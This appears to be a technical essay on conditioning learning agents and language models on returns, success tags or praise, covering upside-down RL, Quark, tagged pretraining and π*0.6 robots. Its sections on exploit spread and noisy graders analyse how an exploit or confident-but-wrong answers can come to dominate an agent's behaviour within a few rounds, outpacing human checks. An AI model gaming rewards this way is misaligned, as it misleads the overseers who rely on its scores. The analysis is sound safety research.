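The upside-down agents that Srivastava and colleagues built start with some episodes of random actions. The program then repeats four steps:

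1. Train the network on stored episodes, labelled with the returns and horizons that actually followed.
2. Pick the stored episodes with the highest returns, and calculate the mean M and standard deviation S of those returns.
3. Play new episodes with target returns drawn at random between M and M + S.
4. Add the new episodes to the store, which keeps only a fixed number of the best episodes so far.

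Suppose half the picked episodes have a return of 80 and half have a return of 100. M is then 90 and S is 10, so the new targets lie between 90 and 100. If a few of the new episodes return 105, they replace weaker ones in the store, which raises M and automatically raises the targets.

Srivastava's group says that choosing which trajectories to train on can bias learning towards higher returns. This loop selects by return twice, first when choosing which trajectories to keep in the store and again when setting targets. The group also warns that learning can stall if the new targets don't lead to meaningfully different data. When testing an agent, they ask for a return of M, assuming it can repeat returns like those already seen, but they note that this doesn't hold in every stochastic environment.

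In 2022, Zheng, Zhang and Grover introduced the online decision transformer, which uses a similar loop. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) describes how it differs from the original decision transformer. The online version learns a probability distribution over actions using log loss, while the original predicted a single action using squared error. Its training also includes an entropy term, which favours varied actions. Variety matters more when an agent collects its own data than when the data is fixed, because an agent that always repeats the same action learns nothing about the others.

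### Why a limit on one round doesn't limit many

A quantilizer with q = 0.05 can make any kind of behaviour at most 20 times as frequent as it was in the data. In the second round, the data come from the first round's policy, so the limit relative to the original demonstrations is 20 × 20 = 400. After three rounds it is 8,000. The trust-region limit on success conditioning also shifts each round, because it is measured from the policy that produced the latest data.

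A method that improves the policy only slightly each round can therefore maximize reward when repeated. In Russo's two-armed bandit, one round of success conditioning raises the probability of choosing the better arm only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. But each round multiplies the odds of choosing that arm by 0.505 / 0.495, or about 1.02, so after 230 rounds the agent picks it 99 per cent of the time.

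The average return rises faster in the three-action example. When the probability of a success label is proportional to return, the average rises from 1.45 to 2.86 after one round, 8.90 after five and 9.96 after ten, out of a possible 10.

These figures assume exact updates. With limited data, a good action can disappear by chance. Action C makes up 1 per cent of the behaviour at the start, so 100 episodes would have a 37 per cent chance of containing no C. A program that imitated only those episodes exactly would never take C again. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* also raises this problem, noting that success conditioning has no forced exploration and could stall.

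### When imitation follows the policy gradient

REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. It runs some episodes, then adjusts the network to make the actions in them more likely, in proportion to the reward each episode earned. On average, these adjustments follow the *policy gradient*, the direction in which small changes to the network's parameters raise the expected reward fastest.

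Russo proves that imitating successes starts off in exactly this direction. Let ρ be the success rate of the policy that produced the data, and let ℓ be the log loss on its successful trajectories, summed over each episode. At the moment when the new policy still equals the old one,

−∇ℓ = (1 / ρ) × ∇ρ

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The left side is the direction that reduces the imitation loss fastest, and the right side is the direction that raises the success rate fastest, times a positive number.

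The proof is short:

1. The success rate is the sum of P(τ) × R(τ) over all trajectories τ, where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The gradient of P(τ) equals P(τ) times the gradient of log P(τ).
2. The logarithm of P(τ) is the sum of log π(a | s) over the actions, plus terms for the environment's own chances. Those terms don't depend on the network, so their gradient is zero.
3. The gradient of the success rate is therefore the average, over all trajectories, of R times the gradient of Σ log π(a | s). Failures contribute nothing. The imitation loss averages the same quantity over successes only, which amounts to dividing by their share, ρ.

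The two-armed bandit gives a quick check. A single parameter θ sets the probability p of choosing arm 2 through p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), and p starts at 0.5. The success rate then rises with θ at a rate of 0.01 × p × (1 − p) = 0.0025. Arm 2 makes up 50.5 per cent of the successes, and the imitation loss falls with θ at a rate equal to that share minus p, or 0.005. The second rate is twice the first, which matches 1 / ρ = 2.

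The two methods diverge after the first step. If the program keeps training on the same successes, p rises to 0.505 and stops, because the model then matches the data. If it collects new episodes after every step, arm 2's share of the successes is always slightly above the current p, so p keeps climbing towards 1. The loss and the steps have the same form in both cases, so whether the agent ends up imitating its data or approaches reward maximization depends only on how old the data is.

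Describing a system's training as purely supervised therefore gives little information about the system. Repeatedly discarding failures and collecting new data favors reward, even though the log loss itself does not. The factor 1 / ρ can also make imitation steps longer than REINFORCE steps. If one episode in 10,000 succeeds, they are 10,000 times as long at the same step size setting.

In practice, most systems fall between the two extremes. Russo points out that collecting and labelling episodes often takes far more resources than extra training on existing data, so it makes sense to take many steps per batch. The identity also assumes one fixed definition of success. If the program raises the threshold for success every round, the first step of each round follows the gradient of a different success rate.

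### Several goals at once

Russo's theory implies that repeated exact rounds never lower the success rate, but Eysenbach and colleagues found a case in which one round lowers reward by about 13 per cent. Their agents take a goal as the command and pursue different goals in different episodes. They then learn from each episode as an example of how to reach whatever they actually reached.

Eysenbach's group splits a round of this training into two steps. An averaging step merges everything the agent did in a state into one policy, regardless of which goal it was pursuing. An improvement step then weights the merged policy's actions by their Q-values for each goal:

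merged(a | s) = Σ P(g | s) × old(a | s, g)

new(a | s, g) ∝ merged(a | s) × Q(s, a, g)

where the sum runs over the goals g, and ∝ means that the right side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The averaging step can lose more than the improvement step gains. In the 13 per cent example, the agent makes a single choice and has two equally common goals that call for different actions.

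The group also proves that performance can fall in successive rounds. In a test with three actions and three goals, repeated training produced the best policy for one goal but left the policies for the other two worse than at the start.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to work by hand. An agent has one move, and its goal is equally likely to be finishing at home or away. "Stay" leaves it at home with probability 0.6, and "go" takes it away with probability 0.6. The best policy is to stay when the goal is home and go when the goal is away, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

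Suppose the agent already follows that policy. Over both goals, it chooses "stay" and "go" equally often. Of the episodes that end at home, 60 per cent began with "stay" and 40 per cent with a "go" that failed. Training treats those failures as examples of how to get home, so the new policy for that goal stays only 60 per cent of the time. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

| Data collection | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
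|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both goals, best policy at start | 60% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Both goals, random policy at start | 50% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Home only, random policy at start | 50% | 52% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 59.7% |

Russo's guarantee compares the new policy with the policy that produced the data. In the first row, that is the merged policy, which reaches either goal half the time, so the new policy is an improvement, from 50 to 52 per cent. But the agent had been using a separate policy for each goal and succeeding 60 per cent of the time, so its performance fell. In the third row the agent pursues only one goal, so there is nothing to merge, and every round improves on the last. Eysenbach and colleagues show that exact updates are then guaranteed to reach the best policy for that goal.

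Repeating the process with the same target can even correct errors caused by luck. In Brandfonbrener's example, where the good action made up 1 per cent of the data, one round raised the average return from 0.02 to 0.5, and a second would raise it to 0.98. But the guarantee still covers only the chance of hitting the target. In the example where a safe action returns 0.99, a target of 1 selects the long shot in the first round, and later rounds never restore the safe action.

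Eysenbach's group trains a second network, which predicts actions without seeing the goal, to keep several goals without the loss. The ratio of the first network's probabilities to the second's is proportional to the Q-value, and the agent uses it to reweight its old policy for that goal. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the correction produced a median gain of only 3 per cent. The median gain was 149 per cent when the researchers skewed the recorded actions and 62 per cent when they skewed the mix of goals. The standard tasks may therefore be unusually favourable to the uncorrected method.

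Averaging probably harms return-conditioned agents less than it harms agents with unrelated goals. Srivastava's agents draw their target returns from a narrow range, and similar targets often require similar actions.

### Why near-deterministic environments are safer

Štrupl and colleagues (2022) prove that the loop can't converge to the best policy if, with one step left, two goals have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. Both goals share the merged policy, so only the Q-values can make the choice of action differ between them. The new policy could choose "stay" every time for one goal and "go" every time for the other only if the wrong action's Q-value were zero, as it is in a deterministic environment.

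In the home-or-away example, if each move works with probability α, the loop's success rate settles at (1 − α)(2α − 1) below the best possible. That gap is 8 percentage points when α is 0.6, about 1 point when α is 0.99, and zero when α is 1.

Štrupl and colleagues (2025) extend this to longer episodes. They prove that the loop finds the best policy in a deterministic environment, and that after any fixed number of rounds it does nearly as well when the environment is close enough to deterministic. For an unlimited number of rounds, their proof requires either that the starting situations include every state and command that matters, or that each of those has only one best action. The general case is still open, but the result holds without this extra condition if every round mixes some random action into the new policy. That version is close to the online decision transformer with its entropy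 term.

The stability result is consistent with the earlier finding that a little randomness can greatly reduce performance. The result assumes that the starting policy stays fixed while the randomness shrinks. In Brandfonbrener's example, the good action became rarer as the randomness shrank, so the loss remained.

The 2025 paper also gives examples of stochastic environments in which a tiny change to the odds causes a large jump in the loop's success rate. All its proofs assume unlimited data, a fixed mix of commands and no store of older episodes, so they don't directly apply to agents like Srivastava's, whose targets rise as they learn. Schmidhuber originally reserved this version of the loop for deterministic environments, but later researchers also used it in stochastic ones, sometimes successfully.

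### How fast an exploit spreads

In his post on generative modelling, Marks suggested that an agent of this kind would adopt a newly discovered exploit slowly, giving people time to intervene. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a capable agent learns a model of its environment, so in principle a single example is enough to change its plans. A mouse that finds food once in a new arm of a maze may go straight there the next time.

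Marks replied with a case in which the program stores 10,000 episodes, one of which contains an exploit, and asks for a return in the top 5 per cent. The top 5 per cent is 500 episodes, and a model that always used the exploit would predict the other 499 very badly. If using the exploit were a single choice, a model that made it 99 per cent of the time would have an average log loss of 4.60 on the 500 episodes, compared with 0.014 for a model that made it once in 500 times. Training should therefore make the exploit only slightly more common.

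The commenter answered that if returns had clustered around 100 and one suddenly came in at 10,000, the agent might discard its earlier estimate of the possible returns, make 10,000 its target from then on, and change its behaviour at once. Marks said that this misdescribes the online decision transformer. The program calculates the percentile from stored episodes, so the model doesn't have to estimate it, and the model imitates past episodes that had the requested return rather than trying to achieve it.

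Marks has the stronger argument for the procedure he describes, but the commenter's worry applies to other ways of setting targets, including the one in upside-down reinforcement learning. Suppose the 10,000 returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, except for one return of 10,000, and the program calculates the mean M and standard deviation S from the top 500. The outlier raises M from about 131 to 151 and S to about 440, so the next targets range from 151 to about 590. Nearly all of them are above every ordinary return and far below the exploit's. The program has no stored episodes with returns in that gap to imitate, so its behavior could change suddenly and in ways that are hard to predict.

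Even with a percentile target, an exploit may take only a few rounds to spread. The table shows this for an exploit that starts in one demonstration in 10,000, as in the racing record. In the middle column, the agent trains only on the latest episodes in each round. In the last column, it trains on the demonstrations in the first round and on an equal mix of demonstrations and the latest episodes in every later round.

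| Episodes | Share with exploit, old data discarded | Share with exploit, half demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| After round 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| After round 2 | 4% | 2.1% |
| After round 3 | 80% | 21% |
| After round 4 | 100% | 100% |

The calculation assumes that:

- the exploit always scores higher than honest play;
- the environment is deterministic, and the model matches the top 5 per cent of its training data exactly;
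- the program recalculates the top 5 per cent every round;
- each round has enough episodes for chance not to matter, and nobody removes the exploit.

Discarding old data makes the exploit's share grow 20-fold each round until it fills the top 5 per cent. If demonstrations make up half the data, the share still grows tenfold each round, and the exploit takes over by round 4. The demonstrations would have to make up more than 95 per cent of the data to prevent a takeover. At 99 per cent, the exploit would level off at about 0.25 per cent of episodes, but the agent would then learn little from its own attempts.

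People checking the agent would have little time to notice the exploit. If they looked at 100 random episodes after each round, they would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing it after round 1 and a 98 per cent chance after round 2. The next round of training would then raise the exploit's share of episodes from 4 to 80 per cent. A real program that replaces its stored episodes gradually would take more training updates to reach 80 per cent.

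Most of this growth comes from raising the target. Suppose instead that the target is fixed, and any return at or above the 95th percentile of the original demonstrations meets it. In a deterministic environment, every episode after round 1 meets the target, so further rounds change nothing and the exploit stays at 0.2 per cent of episodes. A fixed target gives less protection in a stochastic environment. If honest play meets it 90 per cent of the time and the exploit always does, each round multiplies the odds of the exploit by 1.11, and after about 59 rounds the exploit appears in half of all episodes. Yudkowsky's apprentice had a similar reason to keep refilling the cauldron even though its score was capped.

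## Return conditioning in language models and robots

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Daniel Russo treats this as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Engineers can therefore condition text on a score much as they condition game play on a return. They score each piece of text, put a label for the score in front of it and train the model with log loss as usual. To generate text, they start with the best label and let the model continue.

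### Tagging sentences as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried this during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Their models were small by today's standards, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. An automatic scorer rated each sentence of text or line of code. The researchers put a "good" tag before each one that reached a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. The three tasks were to avoid offensive language, avoid personal information such as email addresses, and follow a style guide for Python code.

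The toxicity classifier gave the model's text an average score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011, about 13 times lower, after pretraining with tags. Tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents. A model trained this way also learns to predict the tags, so it could generate the "bad" tag halfway through a document and then write text to match. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) prevented this by setting the probability of the "bad" tag to zero during generation.

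Deleting low-scoring documents was almost as effective at reducing unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it did the most damage to the model's general abilities. A model trained with tags can still learn grammar and facts from an offensive sentence, much as the decision transformer could learn how the ball moves from poor games of Breakout. The tags did less well on a test of writing working programs, where deletion was the only method to match ordinary pretraining.

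Introducing the tags earlier in training also helped. On the personal information task, where lower scores are better, the average score was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half, and 0.0023 with tags only in roughly the last tenth.

Korbak and colleagues graded the models with the same scorers that had assigned the tags, so the results reflect any mistakes the scorers make. They also used another language model to search for prompts that would provoke bad output. The tagged models did far better than the ordinary one on these prompts, but their scores were still getting worse after ten rounds of searching.

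### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, had already combined reward labels with the kind of loop in which an agent learns from its own attempts. They started with GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, and repeated three steps:

1. Generate text under the best label, score it and add it to a store.
2. Sort the store by score, divide it into five equal groups and give each group its own label.
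3. Train the model on all five groups by log loss, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

In the toxicity test, a commercial classifier provided the score. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. It also shows *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a larger language model. Fluent text usually has lower perplexity.

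| Method | Toxic at least once in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| Quark, new text always from the original model | 18.3% | 12.5 |
| Quark, trained on the best group only | 1.4% | 21.9 |

The last two rows come from a separate set of prompts, on which the full method also scored 3.5 per cent. In the fourth row, the model never learns from its own improved text, so the result is close to a single round of conditioning on the top fifth. That round lowers the score from about 52 to 18 per cent, and the loop of training on the model's own improved text lowers it further to 3.5.

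Training on the best group alone reduced toxicity further, but the text became less fluent and much more repetitive. Dividing the store into more groups, which makes the best group more exclusive, had the same effect, but milder.

Human raters didn't fully confirm the classifier's ranking. On these prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12 per cent of pairs and more toxic in another 12 per cent. On prompts for creative writing, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 15 per cent of pairs and more toxic in 8 per cent.

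### Asking for praise

More recent work replaces the tag with written feedback. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a single number discards too much information. In their example, one critique describes a response as redundant but correct, another describes it as compact but full of typos, and both might become a score of 0.8.

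They collect responses from a model, obtain a written comment on each, and train the model to predict the response from the instruction and the comment. A user then supplies the comment they would like to be able to make, such as that the code is correct, efficient and compact. With exact training, the result follows the same formula as other kinds of conditioning:

P(response | instruction, praise) ∝ P(response | instruction) × P(praise | instruction, response)

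Luo and colleagues prove that this also solves a maximization problem in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability of praise and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. It is therefore the exponential rule for choosing targets, with β = 1.

A second stage generates responses conditioned on praise, collects new comments on them and trains again. If every round conditions on the same praise and every update is exact, each round multiplies the policy by another factor of P(praise | instruction, response), up to normalization. After k rounds of conditioning in total, the policy maximizes the same reward with a KL penalty weight of 1/k. As k grows, the method therefore approaches full reward maximization, although it was presented as an alternative to reward optimization.

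The group reports that the method matched or beat two established methods that use numerical rewards in pilot experiments. The group also says the method avoids the risk of reward hacking. There is reason to doubt this, because the formula favours any response that tends to be praised, whether or not the praise is deserved. Suppose one response in ten is confident but wrong, and that such responses receive the requested praise 60 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the correct ones. Each round of conditioning then doubles the odds of a wrong response, raising the share of wrong responses from 10 to 18 per cent after one round and to 64 per cent after four.

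If nearly all the comments in the training data are mixed, a request for pure praise can also call for something with few or no examples there. Luo and colleagues hope that a language model can combine what it learned from mixed comments, as an image generator can draw a banana surfing on the ocean without being trained on such a picture. Their guarantee covers only comments that could occur in the training data. A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow a critique even when it is wrong.

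### How luck gets into text

Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and Russo uses language generation as his example of a deterministic environment. In such an environment, the states the success-conditioned policy visits match those visited by successful trajectories. An exact model therefore reproduces the distribution of successful texts, whereas the two distributions differed for the gambler who bet again after a loss. Randomness can still come from whatever judges the text or replies to it.

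A noisy grader is the simplest case. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and the grader passes 95 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Only 51 per cent of the passed answers are correct. If a model imitates them exactly, its own answers would pass the grader 54 per cent of the time, although every answer it learned from had passed. If the grader's mistakes are independent, a second round of grading and imitation raises the share of correct answers to 91 per cent. But if the grader reliably passes one kind of wrong answer, the error comes from a flaw in the reward rather than luck, and more rounds don't remove that answer.

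Some evidence suggests that real graders are like this. The raters split evenly between Quark and PPO, while the classifier preferred Quark. This suggests that people and classifiers can rank texts differently, though the classifier's preference was slight. Luo and colleagues treat feedback as a random draw and say that human users' comments are often mixed, emotional or uncertain. Neither source gives an error rate for the feedback.

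Correct answers can also come from faulty reasoning. Russo cites STaR, a 2022 method that trains a model on its own written reasoning whenever the final answer is right. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30 per cent of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 44 per cent right, and 32 per cent of those correct answers are guesses. A model that copies the mix of reasoning and guessing in those correct answers would get about 75 per cent of new questions right. This is a large improvement, but the model has also learned to guess from records in which every guess was right. As in the game with the prize and the frog, the records depend on something the model has no access to, in this case the answer key.

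Replies from people and results from software tools introduce chance partway through an episode. Suppose an assistant makes a backup before half of its file edits. With a backup, the task always succeeds, but an edit without one ruins the file 5 per cent of the time. After conditioning on success, the assistant makes backups 51 per cent of the time, because 95 per cent of the edits without a backup also succeeded. This increase is small, and it would be no larger if the ruined file were irreplaceable.

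### Robots that aim to do better than expected

Robots face chance at every step, since cardboard sheets stick together and shirts land in different shapes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that conditions on advantage, the label that had worked best for Kumar's group in 2019. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. Its training has three stages, which can be repeated:

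1. The robot attempts the task, people label each attempt a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The robot model trains on all the data, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input before the actions.

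Each step costs one point. In the task-specific stage, the advantage compares the predictions of the value function 50 steps apart:

advantage = −50 + value after 50 steps − value now

If the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps now and 900 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 1,200 over those 50 steps, the advantage is −250.

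An advantage depends less on luck than a raw return does. It subtracts the return expected from the starting position, so an easy shirt doesn't make every movement look skilful. It also replaces the actual return after the 50 steps with a predicted average, so later accidents don't affect the label.

The second effect can be large. Suppose two ways of gripping a cardboard sheet are equally common, and one saves 50 steps on average. If chance over the rest of the episode varies its length by a standard deviation of 300 steps, a label based on the whole episode is positive 53 per cent of the time for the better grip and 47 per cent for the worse one. A model conditioned on "positive" would then choose the better grip only 53 per cent of the time. If the label is instead based on the 50-step window, chance within that window has a standard deviation of 20 steps, and the value function is accurate,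 the model would choose the better grip 89 per cent of the time.

The protection is incomplete, because a lucky bounce within the 50 steps still leads to a positive label. Only an exact advantage would contain no information about luck. In pretraining, Amin and colleagues use a noisier estimate based on the whole episode, and they report that it works well with large and varied data. They also label every human correction positive, though they acknowledge that experts' corrections vary in quality.

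The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On espresso and varied laundry, the final model had more than twice as many successful completions per hour as a version that had not yet learned from its own attempts at the task, and about half the failure rate. It succeeded about 90 per cent of the time or more on every task except varied laundry. The gains come from the new data and the human corrections as well as the labels. A comparison on T-shirts and shorts isolates the training method better. With the same data, advantage conditioning achieved far more completions per hour than PPO or a method that weights imitation by advantage. The group had to adapt PPO to this kind of model, so this may not be the best PPO could do.

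Another test shows how much the robot's behaviour depends on the definition of success. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers made an upward-facing collar a condition of success, collected 600 attempts in each of two rounds, and reached a success rate of 97 per cent. As with cost labels, people can use a success criterion to target only the faults they have noticed.

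*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Physical Intelligence model that uses more labels. Each episode is labeled with its length, rounded to the nearest 500 steps, and a quality score from 1 to 5, and people mark the segments where the robot made a mistake. At run time, the user asks for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. The labels let the model learn from failures and from the attempts of robots already trained by reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues report that it matches more specialized models on tasks such as making espresso. Unlike an advantage, however, an episode's length also depends on whether the robot happened to get an easy start.

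### A good tag or an extreme score

With a numerical label, a user can request a higher reward than any in the training data. The post *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* suggests that a user might request a reward of 2 from a language model whose training rewards never exceeded 1, but does not test this. The recent systems described here use coarser requests. Both robot models are given labels that occur in their training data, and Luo's group asks for praise in words. Fine-tuning on high-reward responses amounts to keeping only the "good" examples, and Russo describes it as a core part of how developers now train language models after pretraining.

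In a LessWrong post with the same title as their paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and co-authors hypothesize that conditioning on a "good" tag is safer than maximizing reward. They compare it to quantilizing, because the tag gives a model no incentive to keep improving a text that already passes the threshold.

The comparison holds for one round of exact training, but the protection depends on the share of the data that gets the tag, not on the number of tags. A tag that only one sentence in 10,000 gets is as extreme a request as a very high numerical target. Amin and colleagues set their threshold so that about 30 per cent of the pretraining data is positive, as are about 40 per cent of the robot's attempts in later rounds. For T-shirts and shorts, where the early policy was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10 per cent. These are moderate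 requests, but the tag applies to each short stretch of movement, so the changes can compound over an episode.

Another advantage, according to the post, is that a tagged model learns only from existing text and can't influence its own training data. Quark, π\*0.6 and the second stage of Luo's method all lack this advantage because they train on their own output. *ExToken* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning robot models, describes repeated refinement with new experience as part of the π\*0.6 method. Amin and colleagues restart each round from the pretrained model to limit drift, but they keep the data from earlier rounds.

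Even with two tags and fixed data, a user can make the request more extreme. π\*0.6 sometimes trains without the tag, so it can predict actions both with and without it. At run time, the program can exaggerate the difference:

new probability ∝ P(action) × (P(action | positive) / P(action))^β

With β = 1 this is ordinary conditioning. Suppose two actions are equally common, and one earns a positive tag 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. The model chooses the better action 60 per cent of the time with β = 1, 69 per cent with β = 2 and 98 per cent with β = 10. For a single choice like this, using a given β has the same effect as repeating exact conditioning β times with the same chances of a positive tag. Amin and colleagues found that high values of β pushed the robot towards the edge of the movements it had learned and could make its motions too aggressive. They rely mainly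 on the threshold, and keep β between about 1.5 and 2.5 when they use it.
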